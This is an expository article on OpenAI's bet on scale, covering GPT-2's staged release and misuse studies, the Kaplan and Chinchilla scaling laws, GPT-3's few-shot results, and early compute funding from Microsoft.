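# OpenAI's bet on scale, from GPT-2 to GPT-4

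## What OpenAI bet on, and the staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Between 2019 and 2023 it released GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, language models that each took far more computing power to train than the last. OpenAI expected such models to keep getting more capable as they grew, though many researchers at the time did not share that expectation. It came to organize its research, legal structure and fundraising around this bet.

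### Loss, compute and the scaling hypothesis

A language model is a program that puts probabilities on text. Given the opening of a passage, it returns a probability for every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The program is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. In pretraining, the main phase of training, a computer runs the network over a large body of text, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the token each prediction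 is checked against is already in it.

Loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, averaged over the text. If the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, the loss for that token is 1 bit; if it gave one eighth, the loss is 3 bits. Researchers often report the same quantity as perplexity, which undoes the logarithm. At a perplexity of 8, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were picking among eight equally likely tokens. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training. It grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so training a model ten times as large on ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as much compute.

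People discussing "scaling" often confuse three ideas. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, to its size, data or training compute. OpenAI published its own scaling laws in 2020, after GPT-2. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that making neural networks larger, with more data and compute, is enough or nearly enough to produce general intelligence. A scaling strategy is a decision to spend money on larger models. None of these implies another. Loss could fall smoothly while the model never learned arithmetic, and a company could sensibly pay for a larger model while thinking the hypothesis probably false, if the potential gain were large enough.

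The writer Gwern Branwen set out the hypothesis at length in the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. In its strong version, once researchers have a network design that they can enlarge freely, they need only train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to predict all the data. Branwen's argument is based on the loss, a measure of prediction error, given here in bits per character. A program that guesses characters at random has a loss of 8. Learning how often each letter occurs lowers that to about 5, learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4, and at around 2 the sentences start to make sense. People manage about 0.7. The remaining gap is small, but Branwen thinks it holds nearly everything interesting, all of which a model would have to learn to close the gap. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she" lowers the loss by less than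 0.02 bits per character, and keeping track of who in a story is dead lowers it by far less than that.

Branwen had long found this "too much like a magic trick". A perfect predictor of text would have to be intelligent, but the argument doesn't guarantee that a real network would become one. There might not be enough text in the world. The model might keep learning facts and phrasings without learning to reason, or the design might stop improving at some mediocre level. Only experiments could settle this, and they were expensive.

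In the same essay, Branwen contrasted OpenAI with DeepMind, Google's London laboratory. He thought DeepMind held a weak version of the hypothesis, in which researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece, and each piece then scales. OpenAI, with less money and fewer people, was making a "startup-like bet" on the strong version. This is an outsider's interpretation, written after GPT-3's results were known, and OpenAI had much less evidence in early 2019.

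### What OpenAI had to go on

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated how much computation had gone into well-known AI results. Its unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is a million billion operations per second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations. Where a paper gave enough detail, the analysts counted the operations per training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the days of training and an assumed utilisation, usually a third. For AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that made deep learning popular, the two methods gave similar results of 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017, compute rose more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's Law, would have given a sevenfold rise.

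OpenAI added that, within many current domains, more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance". This was an early statement of its bet on scale, but the chart could not support it because it plots the compute laboratories used, not the performance they achieved. The trend also proved a poor forecast. OpenAI had thought it a mistake to be confident that the growth would stop soon, though it granted that cost would eventually limit it. A 2021 post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, estimated that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled less than once since 2018, while the trend implied about ten doublings. Lohn and Musser's figures in *AI and Compute*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also suggest that growth fell short of the trend. They estimated that one of the largest models of 2020 used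 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, but only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero.

The other piece was the first GPT, from June 2018. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer (the network design behind all the later GPT models) to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned it, training it further on labelled examples of each target task. This one general model set new records on 9 of 12 tasks, mostly against systems designed for the task. A side experiment was more telling for what came next, because it showed that the model had picked up some ability at a task just from predicting text, without any fine-tuning. To judge whether a sentence was favourable, the researchers added "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher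 probability. OpenAI reported that this worked about 80% of the time, on par with classic baselines.

### GPT-2 as an experiment in scale

GPT-2 tested whether such by-products grow with model size. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) observed that the web contains many examples of tasks together with their answers. For example, an English news story might quote a politician in French and then translate the quotation. They speculated that a large enough model would learn to do such tasks because doing them helps it predict the text.

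OpenAI's researchers wanted varied text of reasonable quality, so they collected the pages behind outbound Reddit links that had received at least three "karma", the site's measure of approval. Cleaning left about 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text. They removed Wikipedia because many tests draw on it. They then trained four models of the same basic design, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The smallest was equivalent to the original GPT, while the largest had over ten times as many parameters as that model and was trained on over ten times as much data. They tested all four "zero-shot", without training them on the tests' own data.

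| Test | Earlier record | 117M | 345M | 762M | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, perplexity (lower is better) | 99.8 | 35.1 | 15.6 | 10.9 | 8.6 |
| LAMBADA, accuracy | 59.2% | 46.0% | 55.5% | 60.1% | 63.2% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns, accuracy | 85.7% | 87.7% | 92.4% | 93.5% | 93.3% |
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 18.3 | 37.5 | 26.4 | 22.1 | 17.5 |
| One Billion Word, perplexity | 21.8 | 75.2 | 55.7 | 44.6 | 42.2 |

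LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when a person would need at least 50 tokens of context to guess it, so the fall in perplexity from 99.8 to 8.6 is a real gain in the use of long context. The accuracy record is less convincing because it depends on a filter that stops the model from answering with common function words. Without the filter, the largest model got 52.7%. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of ambiguous pronouns, accuracy rose from an earlier best of 63.7% to 70.7%, compared with over 92% for people. The test has only 273 questions, so the gain amounts to about 19 more correct answers.

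GPT-2 did poorly on most practical tasks. The researchers prompted it to summarize news articles by adding "TL;DR:" at the end, and its summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. Its translations into French scored 5 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, which was slightly worse than replacing each word using a dictionary. Its translations from French scored 11.5, against 33.5 for the best system that also learned without paired translations. The researchers were surprised it could translate at all, because they had tried to filter out non-English pages and only about 10 MB of French had slipped through. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of factual questions correctly, while systems that could look things up managed 30 to 50%. But the smallest model had not exceeded 1%. Radford and colleagues wrote that, for practical purposes, zero-shot performance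 was "still far from use-able".

OpenAI tested whether the model had simply memorised the tests by measuring what share of the eight-word sequences in each test set also occurred in the training text. The average was 3.2%, less than the 5.9% overlap between the test sets and their own official training sets. Dropping every overlapping LAMBADA example moved perplexity from 8.6 to 8.7. Memorisation gave a small but consistent benefit, which does not explain the results.

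The finding that mattered most for the bet on scale was that all four GPT-2 models "still underfit WebText", the dataset derived from Reddit. When a model overfits, it does well on its training text and badly on new text, and enlarging it tends to be a waste. Radford and colleagues found that GPT-2's loss was similar on training text and unseen text, that both losses fell together as the models grew, and that more training time still brought improvement. GPT-2 was limited by size and compute, and both could still be increased. Had the 1.5-billion-parameter model fitted its data fully, the case for a bigger one would have been much weaker.

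In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced GPT-2, OpenAI said it expected performance on tasks such as translation to rise with more compute and data, because these tasks are a subset of general language modelling. It was fair to call this a hypothesis, as OpenAI did, since loss had fallen steadily across four models spanning a thirteenfold range of size, but the evidence on abilities was noisier. The gains in ability were also log-linear, meaning that each multiplication of the model's size added a roughly constant amount to the score. If that continued, each further gain of the same size would cost several times as much as the last.

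### Nine months of withholding

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it released the paper, some sampling code and the smallest model, but withheld the larger models, the dataset and the training code. It feared that people would use large models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", such as fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure it was right, and acknowledged that other groups could reproduce the work. OpenAI believed that withholding the models would limit how many groups did so at first and give the field more time for discussion. It promised to return to the subject in six months.

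That post contains no plan to release the larger models in steps. The term "staged release" came in an update in May, along with the 345-million model and an offer to share the larger ones privately with research partners. OpenAI judged that many actors could already train something comparable, and it listed what it had weighed: ease of use, likely replication, evidence of use in the wild, demand for good purposes. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the episode, later described February as the first stage of a staged release, which is tidier than what happened. The 762-million model followed in August and the full one in November. (By then OpenAI counted the three smaller models as 124, 355 and 774 million parameters. They are the same models.)

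Other groups reproduced GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them, and the chip maker NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, at Brown University, did publish one, partly to show how feasible it was. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it acknowledged that larger models were already public. It said it had kept to the staged release to give the field a test case of the complete process.

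Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested how convincing GPT-2's text was. They first used hand-picked samples, which 72% of readers in one group found credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. To remove human selection, they then had a program generate 300 stories per model from the first sentence of an article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated it for believability, accuracy and clarity. The combined scores, out of 10, were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two larger models was not statistically significant. Many readers noticed errors and explained them away.

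OpenAI cited the small final increase in readers' trust as a reason to release the full model, even though its research case rested on larger models continuing to improve. The two positions are compatible, since readers' trust in a short news story can level off while loss keeps falling. Still, the study was an early sign that a steady fall in loss does not necessarily bring a steady rise in a given real-world effect.

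Text from larger models was harder to detect. Solaiman and colleagues found that a simple classifier distinguished machine-written from human text 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, when the models' word choice was unrestricted. A stronger detector, built on a different language model called RoBERTa, reached about 95%. Even that is too inaccurate for a platform where few posts are machine-written. If one post in a hundred is machine-written and the detector errs 5% of the time either way, then among 10,000 posts it catches 95 of the 100 fakes but also flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so about five in six flags are false. OpenAI estimated that deployment would require an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%.

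To look for misuse, OpenAI monitored public forums used by people with a record of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or working tools. The people discussing it understood little of the technology, and Solaiman and colleagues attributed their interest to the media attention after February. However, OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing. The model produced propaganda that was largely consistent with each ideology.

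The lack of observed misuse is good evidence about amateurs who talk in public, and OpenAI used it mainly that way, concluding that the threat from them was less immediate than it had thought. It is weak evidence about states and organised criminals, whom OpenAI admitted it could not monitor well. It also does not show whether withholding the full model worked. For most of those nine months the public had only the smaller models, so one would expect to see no misuse both if the full model was harmless and if it was dangerous but the delay helped.

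### The dispute, and why a lab would want the norm early

Some researchers dismissed the staged release as a publicity stunt. Others had substantive objections, several of them reported in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because a model like GPT-2 was the best tool for detecting its own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought a staged release was of little use for work so easy to copy, but might be valuable as a precedent. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the intent but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted".

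Cohen's argument is only half right. In OpenAI's tests, RoBERTa detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 of equal size did, and from May anyone could train a detector on the roughly 250,000 sample outputs per model that OpenAI had published. But without the full model, outsiders could not fine-tune it as an attacker would, and fine-tuning could make its text harder to detect. Fine-tuning on Amazon reviews cut the accuracy of one of OpenAI's detectors to 76%. The partners could do such work, but they had to submit manuscripts to OpenAI 30 days ahead and needed its written approval to publish, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, later proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing it over unflattering results.

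The charge of publicity-seeking is harder to judge because it concerns motive. The announcement drew attention, some of it from the wrong people. But OpenAI also reported back after six months, recruited outside testers, and eventually released all four models, though it kept back the training code and part of the training data. Jack Clark, its policy director, answered that anyone who succeeds in building AGI will need many past examples of handling high-stakes research, and that where none exist, "you have to generate [your own] evidence".

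That reply makes most sense for someone who believes in scale. If progress comes from enlarging a known design rather than from rare insights, a lab cannot wait for a dangerous insight and then decide what to do, because the method is already public and the next model differs from the last mainly in cost. Dangerous abilities would then arrive as fast as people are willing to pay for them, possibly in several labs at once, and a lab that held back alone would achieve little. Agreement among labs takes time, as OpenAI found when it had to negotiate each partner contract separately and mostly could not learn how far other groups' replications had got. Mistakes in that process do less harm when the model cannot summarise a news article. OpenAI had called for early work on misuse in its 2018 compute analysis, and in August 2019 it wrote that the issues with large models would "grow, rather than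 diminish, over time".

Staged release did not become a settled standard. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes it as a method that some still recommended and others disputed. It also records a failure in 2022, when Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through hosted access first and the weights leaked after 12 days. Another problem, which critics in 2019 could only guess at, is that a norm that allows a lab to hold back a model for safety also allows it to do so for profit, and outsiders cannot easily tell which is happening. OpenAI created a for-profit arm a month after announcing GPT-2, and four years later, in its GPT-4 report, it gave both competition and safety as reasons for not disclosing the model's size.

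## GPT-3: scaling laws and learning from examples in the prompt

The results from GPT-2's four sizes were weak evidence for building a model a hundred times larger. In January 2020 OpenAI published a much broader set of measurements, and in May it published GPT-3, which those measurements had helped to justify.

### Three power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, taken from an enlarged version of GPT-2's dataset. They also varied the number of layers, the width of the network and the amount of text it read between adjustments. Loss followed a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two were not the bottleneck:

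L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, and C the training compute in petaflop/s-days, assuming the lab uses it efficiently. Ten times the parameters cuts the loss by about 16%, since 10^−0.076 is about 0.84, provided there is enough data. Ten times the data cuts it by about 20%, and ten times the compute by about 11%. Halving the loss by adding parameters alone would take about 9,000 times as many, and halving it by adding compute would take about a million times as much. But the compute trend held across eight orders of magnitude, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it bending at the upper end of that range.

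The shape of the network had little effect on its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of the 48-layer design used for GPT-2. A lab could therefore lower the loss by making its existing design bigger, without finding a better one.

That leaves the question of how to divide a budget between a larger model and more training. On the exponents alone, data looks like the better buy, a puzzle that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The answer comes from another fit, of loss against size and the number of training steps S:

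L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

The exponent on steps is ten times the exponent on size, so the loss due to short training shrinks much faster than the loss due to small size. After a modest amount of training, almost all of the reducible loss comes from the model's size, and extra compute lowers the loss more when it is spent on a bigger model. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a lab should stop training while the loss is still about 10% above its final level. Compared with training to within 2% of that level, which they took as typical, this reached the same loss with 2.7 times the parameters and 65% less compute. As the compute budget C grew, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the data only as C^0.27, so ten times the compute should go to a model about five times larger, trained on about twice as much text.

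The scaling laws gave OpenAI a reason to pay for a far larger model. It could estimate the model's loss before paying for it, keep its existing design, and need only a modest increase in text. The GPT-3 paper's list of contributions credits Kaplan and McCandlish with initially predicting that "a giant language model should show continued gains", and with using the scaling laws to guide the choice of model and data size.

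The laws had no theory behind them, though, so nobody could say at what scale they would fail. They also contradicted each other if extended far enough. At around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, the compute law predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed, so at least one had to fail by then. Kaplan and colleagues said their estimate of that point could be off by a factor of ten either way. That point was far beyond their own experiments, but GPT-3 would use 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is within the range of uncertainty.

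### GPT-3 and the three kinds of test

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, the largest of which is GPT-3. The design was nearly the same as GPT-2's. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which the researchers filtered from 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes by favouring pages that resembled better sources. They added books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit, and sampled more heavily from most of the sources they trusted. As a result, training covered Wikipedia about 3.4 times but used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

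Each model read 300 billion tokens. Every token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter on the way forward through the network, and about twice as much work on the way back, when the computer calculates the adjustments. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 had taken tens of petaflop/s-days, against GPT-3's thousands.

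OpenAI's main interest was in few-shot learning, which means doing a task from a handful of examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. A prompt of this kind might read:

```
Translate English to French.
bread = pain
house = maison
cheese =
```

The model continues the text, and a good continuation is "fromage". The test is called zero-shot if both worked examples are removed and one-shot if one is kept. Brown and colleagues usually gave the model 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could read at once. The usual alternative at the time was fine-tuning, which needed thousands of labelled examples per task and produced a separate model for each.

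The sizes in this table are roughly ten times apart. All figures are percentages.

| Test | 125M | 1.3B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage), zero-shot | 42.7 | 63.6 | 72.5 | 76.2 |
| LAMBADA, few-shot | 22.0 | 57.0 | 81.3 | 86.4 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions), zero-shot | 4.2 | 19.7 | 41.8 | 64.3 |
| TriviaQA, few-shot | 7.0 | 32.1 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| PIQA (everyday physics), few-shot | 64.3 | 74.3 | 79.9 | 82.3 |
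| Readers' accuracy in telling generated news from real | 76 | 62 | 55 | 52 |

The earlier record on LAMBADA was 68.0%. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat the 68.0% scored by a fine-tuned system that could look things up. This was a large improvement over GPT-2, which had been close to useless on factual questions.

On LAMBADA, examples in the prompt made the smallest model much worse but raised the largest model's score by 10 points. Brown and colleagues found that the benefit of examples grew with model size on many tasks, and suggested that larger models are better at learning from a prompt. TriviaQA was an exception, with examples adding 16 points at 13 billion parameters but only 7 at 175 billion.

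For the news test, about 80 people per model judged 25 short articles, around half of them machine-written. They were right 86% of the time when the machine-written articles came from a deliberately bad model, and 52% of the time when they came from GPT-3, where guessing gives 50%. A smaller test with articles of about 500 words gave the same result. GPT-3's articles contained factual errors, since the model had only a headline and subtitle to go on, but readers without a search engine could not easily spot them.

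### Does lower loss bring general abilities?

The scaling laws describe loss, but users care about what a model can do. Kaplan and colleagues had called for testing whether lower loss improved performance on useful tasks, and had warned that a smooth loss curve might hide sudden changes in ability. GPT-3 provided such a test. Loss continued to follow the power law over another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight bend, and average accuracy across 42 tests also rose smoothly.

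Individual abilities improved much less predictably. In arithmetic, the 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit addition and subtraction right about half the time and every other kind of problem less than 10% of the time. GPT-3 got 100% on two-digit addition, 80.2% on three-digit addition and 94.2% on three-digit subtraction. Under the scaling law for parameters, loss falls only about 18% over the same increase in size. Part of the jump may come from the scoring, which gave no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. A model that gets each digit of a three-digit answer right half the time gets the whole answer right about 12% of the time; at 95% per digit, it gets 86%. Even so, a person could not have predicted the jump from the loss curve. GPT-3's accuracy also fell quickly as the numbers got longer, to 25 to 26% on four-digit problems and 9 to 10% on five-digit problems.

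GPT-3 still failed at some tasks. In WiC, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance, and rephrasing the prompt didn't help. In ANLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33%. GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the test's three rounds, and the smaller models stayed at chance. None of the eight models could spell a word backwards. Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 was weak at comparing two pieces of text, and suspected that this was because it reads only from left to right. If they were right, making the model larger might be an expensive way to fix the problem.

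So lower loss improves abilities on average, but it doesn't predict whether any particular ability will improve. This is enough to justify buying a larger model, since something valuable will probably improve. It is weaker support for the scaling hypothesis, which also requires that larger models gain the abilities that are still missing.

Yonatan Bisk and colleagues noted in *Experience Grounds Language* (2020) that a recent doubling of model size had gained only 1.5 points on LAMBADA, and concluded that further enlargement was "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues answered with GPT-3's zero-shot score, 8 points above the record. This reply is fair but weaker than it looks, because GPT-3 was ten times the size of the previous record holder. That is a little over three doublings, which at the old rate would have added about 5 points. The few-shot score, 18 points above the record,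 is more impressive.

Brown and colleagues partly agreed with their critic on the broader argument. They wrote in the GPT-3 paper that predicting text treats every token as equally important and gives a model no experience of the physical world, and that scaling this method alone was "likely to hit limits". They thought it would probably need to be combined with other methods, such as learning from human judgements or images. Although OpenAI was betting heavily on scale, its researchers did not endorse the strong scaling hypothesis in print. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a record of a discussion about GPT-3, reports that several participants were bolder and expected the trends to continue in much larger models.

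### Parrots, leaked tests and learning from a prompt

The best-known objection came in 2021 from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that a language model strings words together according to patterns in its training text, without reference to meaning, and that readers supply the meaning. They also objected to how much energy large models use, and to training on collections of web text that are too large to document and that pass prejudices on to the model.

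The objection about data holds whatever one thinks about meaning. Brown and colleagues themselves found that GPT-3 linked words such as "violent" and "terrorism" with Islam more often than with other religions. The claim about meaning is more contested. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, which a model could learn from text. GPT-3's results cannot settle that dispute, but they are evidence against a cruder version of the parrot claim, in which the model only repeats what it has read. OpenAI searched the training data for its three-digit arithmetic test problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation rather than recalling an answer.

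Some other tests overlapped with the training text. The researchers had tried to remove the overlap, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining would have cost too much. Instead, as with GPT-2 on LAMBADA, they flagged the test items that shared a run of words (usually 8 to 13) with the training data and scored GPT-3 again without them. In a quarter of the tests, more than half the items were flagged, but most scores barely changed. On LAMBADA, 43% of the items were flagged, and removing them lowered the score from 86.4% to 86.0%. On PIQA, the score fell by 3 points. It fell by a similar amount for a model 25 times smaller, which suggests that the flagged questions were easier, but the researchers couldn't prove this and marked the result with an asterisk. They also put an asterisk on the Winograd pronoun result, after finding 132 of the test's 273 questions in the training data, and dropped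 several language-modelling tests.

This is reasonable evidence that leakage does not explain GPT-3's main results. It can't rule out reworded copies of questions, which share no long run of words with the originals. The remaining items might also be easier than the removed ones, but Brown and colleagues thought this unlikely because so many of the shifts were close to zero.

It is also disputed whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from the examples in a prompt or only recognizes which familiar task the user wants. Brown and colleagues raised this question themselves and thought the answer varied by task. A few dozen sentence pairs are too few to teach French, so the ability to translate must come from pretraining. On LAMBADA, the examples mainly showed that the answer was a single word; for GPT-2, a hand-written filter had served that purpose. But GPT-3's accuracy at removing random symbols from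 a word, a task people rarely write out on the web, rose from 8% with no examples to 45% with one and 67% with many.

Later experiments found that models use the examples in a prompt both to recognise a task and to learn a new one. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) cites a result supporting the view that prompts only identify tasks: replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones barely hurt performance. If the model were learning from the labels, wrong ones should have ruined its performance. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, then separated the two abilities in GPT-3 and two other families of models. Models achieved respectable scores by recognising the task, even without correct labels, but this ability did not improve with larger models or more examples. The ability to learn new pairings of inputs and labels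 appeared as models grew, and improved with more examples. This finding supports the bet on scale, because increasing model size improved the more general ability.

*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) explains how one model can do both. Pretraining gives the model something like prior expectations about tasks. A few examples are enough to identify a familiar task, but an unusual one takes more examples to overcome those expectations. Few-shot performance also depends on more than size. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that models do worse at few-shot tasks when the competition is stronger. By combining models suited to each ability, they got two small models to beat one with more than twice the parameters.

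### Chinchilla and the corrected recipe

GPT-3 was trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter. For two years other labs took a similar approach with their largest models, using up to 530 billion parameters but still only about 300 billion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that these models were trained on too few tokens for their size.

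The group, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models and estimated the best split between size and data in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and looked for the bottom of the curve. Finally they fitted a formula to all the results:

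L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. The three methods estimated that the best model size grows with compute raised to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. With ten times the compute, a lab should therefore make the model about three times larger and train it on about three times as much text, keeping to about 20 tokens per parameter.

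They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%, with Chinchilla ahead in 51 subjects and behind in 4. GPT-3 had scored 43.9%, but that comparison is less fair because Chinchilla used nearly twice as much compute as GPT-3. This was only one pair of large runs, and a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have been trained on the test questions. Still, the margin was large, and the researchers had predicted the result before training Chinchilla.

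Chinchilla upheld the part of the bet that mattered most to OpenAI, since loss still fell along a regular curve as compute increased. But it changed how that compute should be divided between model size and training data. At 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-3's compute would have been better used to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. That model would also have been cheaper to run. The supply of text, however, became a serious constraint. Kaplan and colleagues had written that "big models may be more important than big data", but on DeepMind's figures a trillion-parameter model would need 21 trillion tokens, about 70 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

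Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their large disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is and normally shrinks over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for runs of every length. A model measured partway through a long schedule has not yet had its small final adjustments, so it looks worse than a model whose schedule was meant to end there. Many of Kaplan's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the trend curves slightly as models grow.

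*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) found that much of the gap comes from how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because the trends looked cleaner without it. This table holds a small share of a large model's parameters but nearly all of a tiny model's. Kaplan's smallest model, counted as 768 parameters, would have had about 400,000 more in its embeddings if it was a single layer eight numbers wide. The 2024 study used DeepMind's formula to simulate 20 models in Kaplan's range of sizes, left out the embeddings, and got an exponent close to 0.73. This is strong evidence that both groups were measuring the same behaviour, and that Kaplan's result held only over a limited range of model sizes and OpenAI extended it too far.

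DeepMind's figures also had problems. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed the data and found the error ranges on the fitted formula implausibly narrow. The published range for the formula's size exponent was 0.454 to 0.455, while the method based on fixed compute budgets gave 0.462 to 0.534. Researchers are still studying the exact formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines DeepMind's exponents with Kaplan's way of linking size and data. On one large collection of training runs, it cut the error in predicting larger models by about two thirds, though it did little better than DeepMind's formula at the farthest extrapolation.

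GPT-3 was still trained on too little text for its size, at 1.7 tokens per parameter. By DeepMind's estimates, training a model of that size on the right amount of text would have taken about 12 times the compute that OpenAI used.

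## Paying for compute: the partnership with Microsoft

Scaling laws let OpenAI estimate what more compute would achieve, but it still had to raise the money to pay for that compute. It had started as a nonprofit funded by donations. Many of its rivals belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and did not pay market rates for computing, which Fortune (2019) called a distinct disadvantage for OpenAI.

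Much of what the public knows about how OpenAI raised the money comes from *Musk v. Altman*. In that lawsuit, Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of turning a charity into a business, and Microsoft of helping him. GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle, went through more than 200 of the emails, slide decks, memos and depositions. The record is partial because Musk's side selected the exhibits to support its claims. The exhibits are good evidence of what executives wrote at the time, but other messages might change how we interpret them.

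### Donated computing, then a refusal

In 2016 OpenAI ran its research on Amazon's cloud, under a contract that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million. That August Altman told Musk he had negotiated a $50 million "compute donation" from Microsoft over three years. Other accounts give the figure as $60 million, probably because Altman later described the terms in an email as $60 million of computing for $10 million, which is also a $50 million donation. OpenAI moved to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft mainly wanted a prestigious customer, and its slides described OpenAI as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

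OpenAI soon wanted far more compute. In June 2017 Musk asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for 10,000 servers with the latest GPUs, the chips that train neural networks. OpenAI planned to use them to train a system that could beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. In August Altman formally requested about $300 million of Azure services. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, told Nadella that the cost made it a "non-starter". Microsoft declined, and OpenAI took the project to Google.

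This request came ten months before the first GPT, so it had nothing to do with language models. OpenAI's leaders already expected large amounts of compute to bring dramatic results, and they sought money long before they had evidence from GPT-2 and GPT-3.

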